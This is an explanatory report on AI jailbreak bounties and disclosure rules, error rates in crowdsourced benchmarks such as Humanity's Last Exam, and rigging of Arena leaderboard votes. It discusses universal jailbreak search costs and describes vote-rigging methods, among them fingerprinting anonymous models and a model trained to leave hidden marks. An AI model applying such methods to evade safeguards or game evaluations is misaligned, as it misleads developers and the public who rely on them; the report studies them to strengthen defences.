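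Limiting the GPT-5.5 round to Codex Desktop made the test easier to control. A developer may use different filters for the same model in a chat service, a coding tool and the interface it sells to other companies. A jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT was out of scope, so an unclaimed prize would be little evidence of how well ChatGPT's safeguards work.

The non-disclosure agreements deter people who want to publish. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids contributors to reveal even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The agreements are a particular problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because the finder may not be free to warn the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a user of the forum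 Hacker News who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought the agreement was "a lot to ask".

OpenAI also says it may pay smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion. A contributor whose prompt works on four of the five questions can't know whether they will receive nothing or several thousand dollars. They may withhold the prompt until it works on the fifth, and if it never does, OpenAI may not learn about a serious weakness.

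### How to read an unclaimed prize

Suppose there is a 50% chance, before a bounty opens, that the safeguards have a flaw that contributors could find. If it exists, somebody claims the prize with probability *q*. If it doesn't, nobody does. When the bounty closes without a winner, the probability that the flaw exists is

0.5(1 − *q*) / [0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.5] = (1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.2, the probability has fallen only from 50% to 44%. If *q* is 0.9, it has fallen to 9%. The starting estimate matters too:

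| Chance that a flaw would be claimed (*q*) | Chance of a flaw after silence, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 47% |

The higher starting estimate may be more realistic. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it tested. Given that record, even a very good bounty that went unclaimed would leave roughly even odds that a flaw remained.

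Entry rules affect *q* through the number of contributors and their skill. If *n* people search independently and each has a chance *r* of finding and reporting the flaw, then

*q* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If 300 people each have a 1% chance of success, the chance *q* that at least one succeeds is 95%. With 30 such people, it is only 26%. Thirty experts with an 8% chance each would raise it to 92%, so a small vetted group can be as informative as a large crowd if the vetting selects for skill. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume independent searches, and people often try the same ideas.

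The size of the reward affects how hard people try to claim a bounty. An expert who sees a 5% chance of winning $25,000 after 40 hours of work can expect about $31 an hour, which many security specialists would turn down. A $50,000 reward would double that to $62.50. People also need to know that the bounty exists. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests advertising such programmes inside the chatbots themselves, where ordinary users would see them.

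Finally, *q* depends on what else a finder could do with the flaw. They could publish it for attention, save it for a later contest, use it, or sell it. If a contributor thinks there is a 60% chance that OpenAI will accept a jailbreak for $25,000, submitting it has an expected value of $15,000, which is less than a criminal's offer of $20,000 in advance. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that somebody might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it.

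Outsiders can't estimate *q* for the private biology bounties without knowing how many people took part, how long they worked and how close they came to succeeding. An organiser could measure *q* by secretly weakening the safeguards in some test sessions. If contributors found nine out of ten planted weaknesses, and these were about as hard to find as real ones, a lack of reports about the real safeguards would be reassuring.

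A claimed prize is easier to interpret than an unclaimed one, but it doesn't show how many other flaws remain. Anthropic's public challenge was more informative than a contest that stops at the first winner, because four teams passed all eight levels within about a week. The earlier group of 183 failed, but they didn't necessarily miss something, because they attacked a different version of the classifiers with a different set of questions.

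### When a reward puts a floor under the cost of an attack

Economists of computer security have long tried to use bounties to measure security. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined the cost to break a system as the least anyone could expect to spend finding and exploiting a flaw in it. If a buyer gets a working attack for $100, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $100. If a standing offer of $25,000 attracts no reports, the cost is supposedly at least $25,000, since anyone who could find a flaw for less would have done so and kept the difference.

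Schechter attached strict conditions to this floor. The developer must pay for every separate flaw, repair each one, and continue until the reports stop. Contributors must also be able to report anonymously, so that anyone who buys a flaw elsewhere for less than the reward can resell it to the developer.

In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) treated the scheme as an auction in which many finders compete to sell to one buyer. In the version Ozment examined, the reward starts low, rises until somebody claims it, and then resets. A finder who waits can earn more but may lose the sale to someone else. The reward therefore rises to roughly the price at which somebody is willing to report a flaw, and the developer doesn't overpay for easy ones.

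Ozment also showed how such a market can fail:

- **Resale.** A finder can report a flaw, collect the reward and sell the same flaw to a criminal before the developer fixes it.
- **Collusion.** Testers can agree to wait for a higher reward, or an employee can plant a flaw for an accomplice to report.
- **Non-payment.** A developer can call a valid report a duplicate, or play down its severity to pay less.
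- **Entry costs.** Testers may have to learn a complicated product before they can find anything, and they bear this cost even if they fail.

Ozment noted that the unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because the reward also has to cover a finder's risk and inconvenience. Suppose breaking a model takes $15,000 worth of work, and the expert who could do it wouldn't sign a non-disclosure agreement for less than $12,000. A $25,000 prize would go unclaimed, although the model costs only $15,000 to break.

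A rule that pays only the first finder can have the same effect. If ten experts could each break a model at a cost of $10,000 and all expected the other nine to enter, a $25,000 prize would be worth only $2,500 to each, so they might all stay away.

OpenAI's biology bounties for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 didn't meet Schechter's conditions. OpenAI chose the contributors, promised only one full prize, and judged the submissions itself. So if the $25,000 prizes went unclaimed, that wouldn't show that a jailbreak cost more than $25,000 to find, although an unclaimed prize is more informative when the reward is higher.

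In ordinary computer security, a company can compare the cost of breaking into a system with the value of what a thief could take. This comparison is less useful in biology, because someone who wants to cause mass deaths isn't looking for a profit. An unclaimed $50,000 bounty therefore doesn't show that they would consider an attack too expensive. A high cost can still stop people with little money or skill.

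### Estimating the cost directly

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published cost estimates that don't depend on anyone claiming a reward. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke known jailbreaks into parts and had software combine them into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced red-teamer specified another 500. The researchers tested all the attacks on four leading models, using requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They first tried each attack on a few requests, then tested only the promising attacks further. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas of harm.

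Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate with 95% confidence that finding one for either model would cost at least $14,200. A failed search can support such an estimate because if none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to try more than 300 before finding one.

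The differences between models are large enough to be informative, but the dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24 per jailbreak for cyberattack requests to Grok 4.5. This is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, including close variants of one another. Timm and colleagues also corrected for these near-duplicates and estimated the cost of finding one reliable jailbreak, which was $206 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and $954 for one who tests each in full. They report that the choice of method doesn't change the ranking.

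The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the cost of building it. FAR.AI says the estimates measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and aren't market prices. The researchers also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which human contributors to a bounty would use. A determined expert might therefore succeed for much less than $14,200, or succeed where the software never would. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's test had found none. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive and a co-author of the leaderboard report, so the example doesn't come from a rival trying to discredit the report.

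The models differed widely except on biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four, including the two that did badly elsewhere. A biology bounty alone may therefore give a poor picture of a model's other safeguards. The biology result may also be too favourable, because FAR.AI's automated judge missed a third of the successful biology attacks in a sample that people had checked.

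FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak also differs from OpenAI's. An attack that worked on exactly 75% of biology questions would count for the leaderboard. If its failures were independent, however, it would succeed on all five questions in a GPT-5.5-style bounty only about 24% of the time. An attacker could therefore have a dangerous and fairly reliable jailbreak without being able to claim the $25,000.

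Davies measured how long experts needed to break models' safeguards. Breaking safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for some other kinds of harmful content. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. An expert who could win a $25,000 bounty in seven hours would earn more than $3,500 an hour. If a prize like that went unclaimed, either the safeguards being tested were much stronger than the ones Davies described, or the people who could break them weren't taking part.

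### Low pay, secrecy and the case for it

The Effective Altruism Forum post offers several explanations for the six small rewards in OpenAI's public safety bounty. The most likely, according to the post, is that OpenAI's products are robust, but too few people may have heard of the programme, or OpenAI may have interpreted the rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it accepts or rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The post also objects to the rule that an attack on an agent must work at least half the time, because a rare failure can still do great harm. An attack that works once in ten tries wouldn't qualify, but someone who sent it to 1,000 users could expect about 100 successes.

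Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers grade jailbreaks against unpublished rubrics and have a reason to play down the results, since a confirmed universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They also suggest that companies may leave reports unanswered for fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff. They base this on legal scholarship and OpenAI's earlier support for a bill limiting liability, not on evidence about how any company handled a particular report. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, the only response was automated.

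Developers nevertheless have good reasons for secrecy about biology. A published jailbreak may let other people extract dangerous information before the developer fixes it. The model's answers can also be dangerous themselves, and remain so after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they object to confidentiality agreements that last indefinitely and cover everything. They propose letting contributors describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period, and report it to governments and other affected developers.

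Google rejects disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and asks users to report bad answers through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also found that Google's forms offered no way to describe a jailbreak method. A developer would presumably want to know about a jailbreak even if fixing it took months.

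Anthropic already has more open rules for other flaws. Its HackerOne policy for ordinary security flaws supports researchers' right to publish. In 2026 Anthropic also opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 and proposed a scale for rating their severity. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open rules for cyber than for biology to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. Another possible explanation is that defenders can fix vulnerable software once they know about an attack, but nobody can quickly make the world less vulnerable to a pathogen.

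In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected developer and publish statistics. It would pay finders from a fund supported by the developers. Ozment had proposed a trusted third party for similar reasons. It would verify reports and hold the reward money so that a developer couldn't avoid paying. Software security has a coordinating body, CERT/CC, which has handled reports since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released a tool that sends it reports of AI flaws, but developers can still ignore the reports CERT/CC forwards. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a complaint from a researcher who, together with people from CERT, had described several jailbreaks of Anthropic's models in July. According to the researcher, one of the jailbreaks still worked and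 Anthropic hadn't replied.

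## Why questions chosen because models fail contain more errors

Some crowdsourced benchmarks reward contributors for questions that leading models get wrong. A model's answer may differ from the answer key because the question is hard or because the key is wrong. An organiser who keeps only the questions that models fail therefore keeps nearly all of the faulty ones but only a small share of the sound ones.

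### How Humanity's Last Exam collected its questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert knowledge with 2,500 questions, many of them in mathematics and the sciences. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it because models had come close to perfect scores on older tests. People often cite models' scores on it in debates about AI risk as evidence of how close models are to human experts.

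*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which may have mattered more to a young researcher than $500.

Contributors submitted each question with its answer and an explanation. The organisers' software tested it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the question went forward only if they failed. The rule was slightly looser for multiple-choice questions, since a model can guess the right answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers.

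The reviewers had relevant expertise, but many questions were too specialised to check quickly. Their instructions said they didn't have to verify the full explanation if that would take more than about five minutes, and could concentrate on whether the question followed the guidelines. This was practical, because spending an hour on each of 13,000 questions would take one person more than six years of full-time work. But the filter had already removed the questions that were easiest to confirm, which were those on which a model had independently reached the contributor's answer.

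A contributor can benefit from an error without cheating. Someone whose first version of a question is too easy will probably reword it until every model fails, and may not notice that the last change made the question ambiguous instead of harder.

### The selection effect

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer key, and the models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly. A filter that keeps only the questions models fail removes 760 of the sound questions and leaves 190. It removes none of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that works out the right answer is marked wrong. Of the 240 questions left, 50 are faulty, so the share with wrong keys has risen from 5% to 21%.

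In general, if a share *e* of submitted questions has a wrong key and the filter rejects a share *a* of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

*e* / [*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

The table gives the result for several values:

| Wrong keys before filtering | *a* = 50% | *a* = 80% | *a* = 90% | *a* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 9% | 17% | 29% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 34% | 51% |
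| 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% | 69% |

The share of selected questions that contain errors grows as models improve, even if contributors are as careful as before. Adding models to the filter has the same effect, because each one is another chance for a sound question to be answered correctly and rejected.

The same arithmetic applies to a single contributor. If *a* is 80%, someone who is 95% sure of an answer should be only 79% sure after seeing the models disagree with it. But in the contest, that is when they learn that their question has passed.

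The formula assumes that models never match a wrong key, but they sometimes do, by guessing or because they share the contributor's misconception. If they match 40% of the wrong keys in the example, 30 faulty questions remain beside the 190 sound ones, and the share of errors falls to 14%. The filter increases that share as long as models match wrong keys less often than correct ones.

The formula also uses the same *e* for easy and hard questions. People probably make more mistakes when they write hard questions, so the true share of wrong keys could be higher. Later review can reduce it. If reviewers catch half of the 50 errors and keep all the sound questions, the share falls to 12%. If they also reject half of the sound questions for being dull or badly written, it goes back to 21%.

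By the exam's own figures, about 19% of attempts passed the filter. If all faulty attempts passed, an error rate of 3% among attempts would become 16% among the questions sent to reviewers, and 5% would become 27%. This estimate is rough because one question could account for several attempts.

Wrong answer keys make models look less capable than they are. If 21% of keys are wrong and a perfect model never matches them, it scores 79%. A government that treated 80% on such a test as a warning sign would get no warning even if a model were perfect.

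### The effect measured on images

The effect is hard to measure directly on an exam, because someone has to establish the correct answer to every question, including those the filter removed. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured it on ImageNet instead, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects they show. Other researchers had already relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could apply a filter and count the wrong labels among the images it kept.

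According to the relabelling that Guo mainly relies on, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the images that one standard model got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 models in the main group got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 were correctly labelled photographs of a single object that no model named, which is the kind of image someone building a hard test would want.

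The simple formula would have predicted that about 88% of the images left by the strictest filter were mislabelled. By Guo's counts, only about a fifth of the mislabelled images survived that filter, so the formula's assumption that models never match a wrong label was far from true. The models had been trained on ImageNet's own labels, so they had probably learned some of the same mistakes, and the filter removed an image if even one of the 66 models matched its label. Even so, mislabelled images survived more than ten times as often as correctly labelled ones.

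Careful human selection can undo the effect. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear images of single objects from photographs that had fooled a standard model. One annotator relabelled 200 of these images for Guo without seeing any model's answer, and found wrong labels in 10% of the 140 that were clear enough to decide. That is no higher than in ImageNet as a whole, although the 60 undecided images leave a lot of room for error. AdVQA, a set of image questions that had fooled models, had fewer disputed answers than the older set Guo compared it with, 10.5% against 19.2%. Questions that annotators considered invalid had been removed from AdVQA.

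### What audits of the exam found

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and found about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The listed answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists had made only a few atoms of it, each lasting about a millisecond, and FutureHouse objected that it is probably not a gas. A model that knows a lot of chemistry could easily fail this question.

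The organisers then did their own check with several experts per question. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The figure for that subset rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert counts against an answer, a rule they consider closer to FutureHouse's method. Some reviewers found an old paper or a basic concept that supported the listed answer and that the others had missed. This is a fair argument for using several reviewers, and it explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. But even at 18%, nearly one answer in five was doubtful in subjects that matter for judging biological risk.

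Physics has similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, in a close review of 99 text-only physics questions with exact answers, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue required an assumption about the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that chose it would be marked wrong despite sound reasoning.

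The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, and Zhai and colleagues ran several models up to eight times on each question as a further check. Their own experts made the final decisions and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, which produced 1,143 revised questions. Zhai and colleagues couldn't settle the remaining 689.

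These numbers don't mean that 73% of the exam was wrong. The reviewers accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, and some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. But many revisions corrected real errors. For example, one answer key placed the damage that causes complete paralysis of an eye-movement nerve in the wrong part of the brain.

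Average scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on the corrected exam, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 33% to 43% overall and from 14% to 52% on the changed questions. The models' stated confidence also matched their accuracy better after the corrections, because some of their apparent overconfidence had come from confident, correct answers that had been marked wrong.

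The seven models in the main results table kept the same order, except that two of them were no longer tied. The errors therefore matter more for judging how close models are to experts than for judging which model is best.

Models also helped propose some of the repairs, so a few corrected keys may have moved towards a popular but wrong answer. The auditors worked for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. But other companies' models gained about as much, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the gains.

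*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger change. Physicists, mostly at Yale, reviewed the exam's physics questions and excluded the flawed ones, leaving 116 of 202. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

To save time, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed on every attempt in a separate run. Removing such questions raises the score whether or not they are flawed. If the model had scored zero on the 86 excluded questions, removing them would have raised its score to about 82%, slightly above its actual result. The result therefore depends entirely on whether the physicists were right to exclude them. The method also can't find questions where the model's answer matched an incorrect answer key, so it corrects only the errors that lowered the score.

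Most of the model's failures may still have been caused by errors in the exam. If 21% of a test's answer keys are wrong and a newer model correctly answers 80% of the sound questions, then out of 100 questions it is marked wrong on 21 faulty ones and about 16 sound ones, so 57% of its apparent mistakes are errors in the test. This share grows as models improve, even if nobody adds another question.

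Strong models can also have this effect on tests built without a failure filter. Ansari and colleagues also audited samples from three benchmarks that draw on existing physics exercises and exams or resemble them in difficulty. Of 152 apparent failures, they attributed 148 to the benchmark or to the program that graded the answers. In one case, the key gave the tension in a rope as √6*P*/18, and the program gave the model no credit for answering *P*/(3√6), which is the same quantity. A grader that rejects correct answers affects a failure filter the same way a wrong key does, because it makes the question look impossible.

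Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. The research institute Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, an OpenAI-supported set of several hundred unpublished problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. Evidently, very hard questions can contain errors even when experts write them and they are kept secret.

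### Collecting hard questions with fewer errors

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions in spring 2026, most of them during a three-day workshop at a Max Planck institute in Leipzig. Contributors received no money for their questions, so a faulty one earned them nothing.

The organisers also filtered on model failure, but less strictly. Five models attempted each question without seeing the answer, and the question could go forward if at most three got it right. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of answer keys are wrong and each model has an independent 50% chance of answering a sound question correctly. If all five must fail, about 3% of the sound questions survive and 63% of the remaining keys are wrong. If up to three may succeed, 81% of the sound questions survive and only 6% of the remaining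 keys are wrong. Real models tend to find the same questions hard, so the difference would be smaller, but the looser rule would still leave a lower share of wrong keys.

A contributor whose question passed then had to write out a full solution. Neither the models nor the other contributors used it. Its purpose was to make the author think the answer through, and in several cases it exposed a mistake. Three audits followed:

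- **Other contributors.** Everyone could see all the questions, answers and model solutions, and their discussions led to corrections, some of them major.
- **AI review.** A language model checked every submission and flagged 16 possible mathematical problems. Authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three.
- **Original authors.** They looked again at questions that no model had solved after many attempts.

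Authors corrected four more answers during the later model runs. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's, and the fourth did not. The model's answers were therefore a useful reason to recheck, but authors didn't simply adopt them.

By the end of September, at least one model had reached the recorded answer on 99 of the 100 questions. The guidelines required answers that nobody could realistically guess, so these matches are good evidence that few of the recorded answers are wrong, unless an author and a model made the same mistake. An organiser who keeps only questions that every model fails can't confirm the answers this way until better models arrive.

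However, the questions didn't stay hard for long. The best model solved 44 of them in a single attempt in May and 91 in September, when it could also search the web and run code. Some of the later models may have been trained on the questions, which had been public since June. Stump and colleagues conclude that exercises based on published research have reached their limits as a test of the best models.

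A prize contest could also pay authors less for questions with errors. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Rein and colleagues (2023) paid writers one bonus when other experts answered a question correctly and another when skilled people from other fields got it wrong. An author whose answer key was wrong would usually lose the first bonus. The scheme therefore favoured questions that only experts could answer over questions that everyone got wrong. Some doubt about the keys remained, because the experts matched them only 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised as their own.

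Another option is to pay people to find errors. Humanity's Last Exam ran a bug bounty after its release, inviting outsiders to report faulty questions. The bounty needed depends on how common errors are. If an expert takes an hour to check a question and values that hour at $50, the bounty has to be about $240 per error to be worthwhile when 21% of answer keys are wrong, and $1,000 when 5% are. A fixed bounty will therefore attract reviewers at first and lose them as errors are removed. An organiser who wants to remove the last errors has to raise the bounty, or pay by the hour and plant a few known errors to check whether reviewers find them.

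An organiser could also delay part of the original prize until other experts have checked the answer, which would give contributors a reason to recheck a question after every model had failed it. But delayed payment would discourage people who need the money soon, and somebody would have to settle disputes in fields with only a few experts.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize was more directly connected to AI safety. Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones, but in 2022 safety researchers offered up to $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. Such a task might reveal a harmful tendency that would grow as companies built larger models. The top prize was $100,000, with second prizes of $20,000 and third prizes of $5,000.

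One winning task was to end a well-known saying with an unusual word. Larger models were more likely to give the memorised ending instead. This failure is fairly harmless, but a model that follows a familiar pattern instead of its instructions could cause trouble elsewhere.

Contributors could test their ideas on public models before submitting them, which creates its own selection effect. Suppose a task has no real trend and a contributor tries it on four sizes of the same model. The scores will drop with every increase in size by chance once in 24 times, so somebody who tries 24 such tasks can expect to find one that appears to show a trend. The organisers therefore also ran submissions on Anthropic and DeepMind models that contributors couldn't use. A trend that came from luck, or from some quirk of the public models, would probably disappear on those models.

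The organisers awarded eleven third prizes and none of the larger ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the winning tasks. Leaving most of the money unspent was probably good for the quality of the results. If the rules had guaranteed a $100,000 winner, the judges would have had to present their best submission as a major discovery. But people who expect an organiser to withhold the main prize may not enter the next contest.

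Some of the trends that held up on the private models did not continue in larger models. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei and colleagues tested the eleven tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much computing power as those in the contest. Performance kept getting worse with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then rose at the largest sizes, and on the last it improved with size.

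Larger models did worse on the winning tasks over the range that the organisers tested, so the reversals don't mean that the tasks contained errors. But the held-out models came from the same generation as the public ones. Testing on them could show that a failure wasn't peculiar to one company's models, but not that it would persist in much larger ones. Whether it persists matters more for a safety argument about future systems.

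### Paying for tasks without requiring failure

The evaluation nonprofit METR and the UK AI Security Institute have also paid outsiders to write tests. In late 2023, METR announced a bounty for difficult tasks to test AI agents, particularly tasks that would take a skilled person hours. The institute announced a bounty a year later for tests of dangerous capabilities.

Measuring difficulty by human time avoids the selection effect described above, because a task doesn't become more valuable when models fail it. A person who completes the task also shows that it can be done and gives the organiser an answer to compare with the author's. Timing people costs much more than asking a few models, especially for tasks that take days. Neither organisation appears to have published how many of the tasks it bought were faulty, so it is unclear how much the method helped in practice.

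## How votes on public leaderboards can be rigged

A crowdsourced benchmark can do without an answer key by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena (distinct from Gray Swan's contest platform of the same name). Its main ranking measures what people like, and a popular model isn't necessarily safe. But it is the best-studied system scored by public votes, which makes it a good guide to what could go wrong if the public voted on harm.

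A high rank is valuable advertising for a developer. Arena also sells evaluations to developers, a business that had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

### From votes to ratings

According to Arena's *FAQ*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and picks a new pair. Votes cast after the names appear don't count.

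Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. On the scale used for chess ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points gives the stronger one about 64%. The software looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the recorded votes together.

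Suppose a leaderboard has only two models, A and B, and A has beaten B 520 times and lost 480 times. The best-fitting rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(520/480), or 13.9 points. One more win for A raises it to 14.2. If A had won 52 times and lost 48, the gap would also have been 13.9 points, but one more win would have raised it to 17.2. A false vote therefore has about ten times as much effect when there are a tenth as many votes. An attacker would need 41 false votes to put B ahead in the first case and five in the second.

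This makes new models easier targets. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lets a model join the ranking once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an April version of the policy, also allowed the site to show new and leading models more often, which would save an attacker time.

### Recognising a model without its name

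Anonymity is the main protection against rigging, because people who want to promote a model can't do much if they don't know which responses it wrote. But models have characteristic wording and layout, which an attacker can learn to recognize.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, measured how well this works on 22 models. The team included Arena's organisers. The simplest method, asking "Who are you?", revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time. Arena already discarded votes on conversations that mentioned a model's name, so the researchers also tried a method that doesn't need the name to appear.

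The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 200 prompts per category, and trained a simple program to tell one model's answers from the other models' by counting words. With ordinary English prompts, the program was right 92 to 96% of the time for the seven models listed in the main comparison. Answer length alone gave 63 to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompts about mathematics or code, and prompts in languages other than English, gave higher accuracy than ordinary English prompts. With the best prompts, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models.

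That figure comes from a test in which half the answers came from the target. On a site with 129 models, each model appears in only about 1.6% of battles (Arena's term for comparisons). If the program misses 5% of the target's answers and wrongly flags 5% of other models' answers, then in 10,000 battles it will recognise the target about 147 times and raise a false alarm about 960 times. The mistaken votes would mostly be noise, but they would add to the attacker's work and might attract attention. An attacker can reduce them by skipping doubtful cases.

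The site helps attackers learn to recognize models, because it reveals which models wrote the answers after each vote. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a small informal test with variations on a question about how to win bets. Google's answers tended to begin with "Winning", while Anthropic's had a visibly different structure. Castle sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but its observation fits the larger study.

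A developer that wants to promote its own model has an even easier task. It can log everything the model writes and check whether an Arena answer is in the log, or train the model to leave a hidden mark in its text.

### How many votes a change of rank takes

Huang and colleagues simulated attacks on a record of 1.67 million real votes from about 477,000 people. The simulated attacker kept submitting prompts and voted only when the program detected the target:

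| Change of rank | Votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 1st to 2nd, to harm a rival | 557 | 35,000 |

Moving a model one place up or down within the top five took between 163 and 3,125 votes. The hardest move was pushing down the third-placed model, which had by far the most genuine votes. The number of prompts is a better measure of effort, because about 98% of prompts produced no useful vote.

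*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the battles this attacker skips. A vote between two other models can also change the target's rank, because all the ratings are calculated together.

An attacker can raise a model's rank by adding false votes to battles in which it doesn't appear. In an example with four models, the target and model C have 50 wins each against each other, as do the target's rival and model D. C has lost to D by 48 wins to 52. The target therefore has the same rating as C, the rival has the same rating as D, and the target is 13.9 points behind its rival. If an attacker adds five false wins for C over D, C moves 3.3 points ahead of D, which also puts the target 3.3 points ahead of its rival. On a real leaderboard each model has met many others, so a single vote has a much smaller effect,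 but it can still change the ratings of models that weren't in the battle.

Min and colleagues tested vote rigging on about 1.7 million historical votes across 129 models. They write that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, but their main results come from adding 20,000. Under ideal conditions, where the attacker knew every model's name, these votes raised the target model by an average of four places when the attacker rigged only the battles it appeared in, and by about ten when the attacker rigged all battles. In one test, the target rose five or six places even though it never appeared in the new battles.

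The method also worked fairly well under harder conditions. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the battles, the gain fell to between four and six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other people reduced the gain by only about one place. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where a trained program had to guess the names, the target rose by an average of three places when the attacker had only the public ratings and five when the attacker had the full voting record.

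Huang and colleagues count only votes in battles where the attacker thinks the target is present, while Min and colleagues count votes in every battle. If every battle is counted, moving from second place to first in the table above would take 45,000 votes, not 696. In several of Min and colleagues' tests, the target also started in 92nd place, where a gain of ten ranks would attract much less notice than a change at the top.

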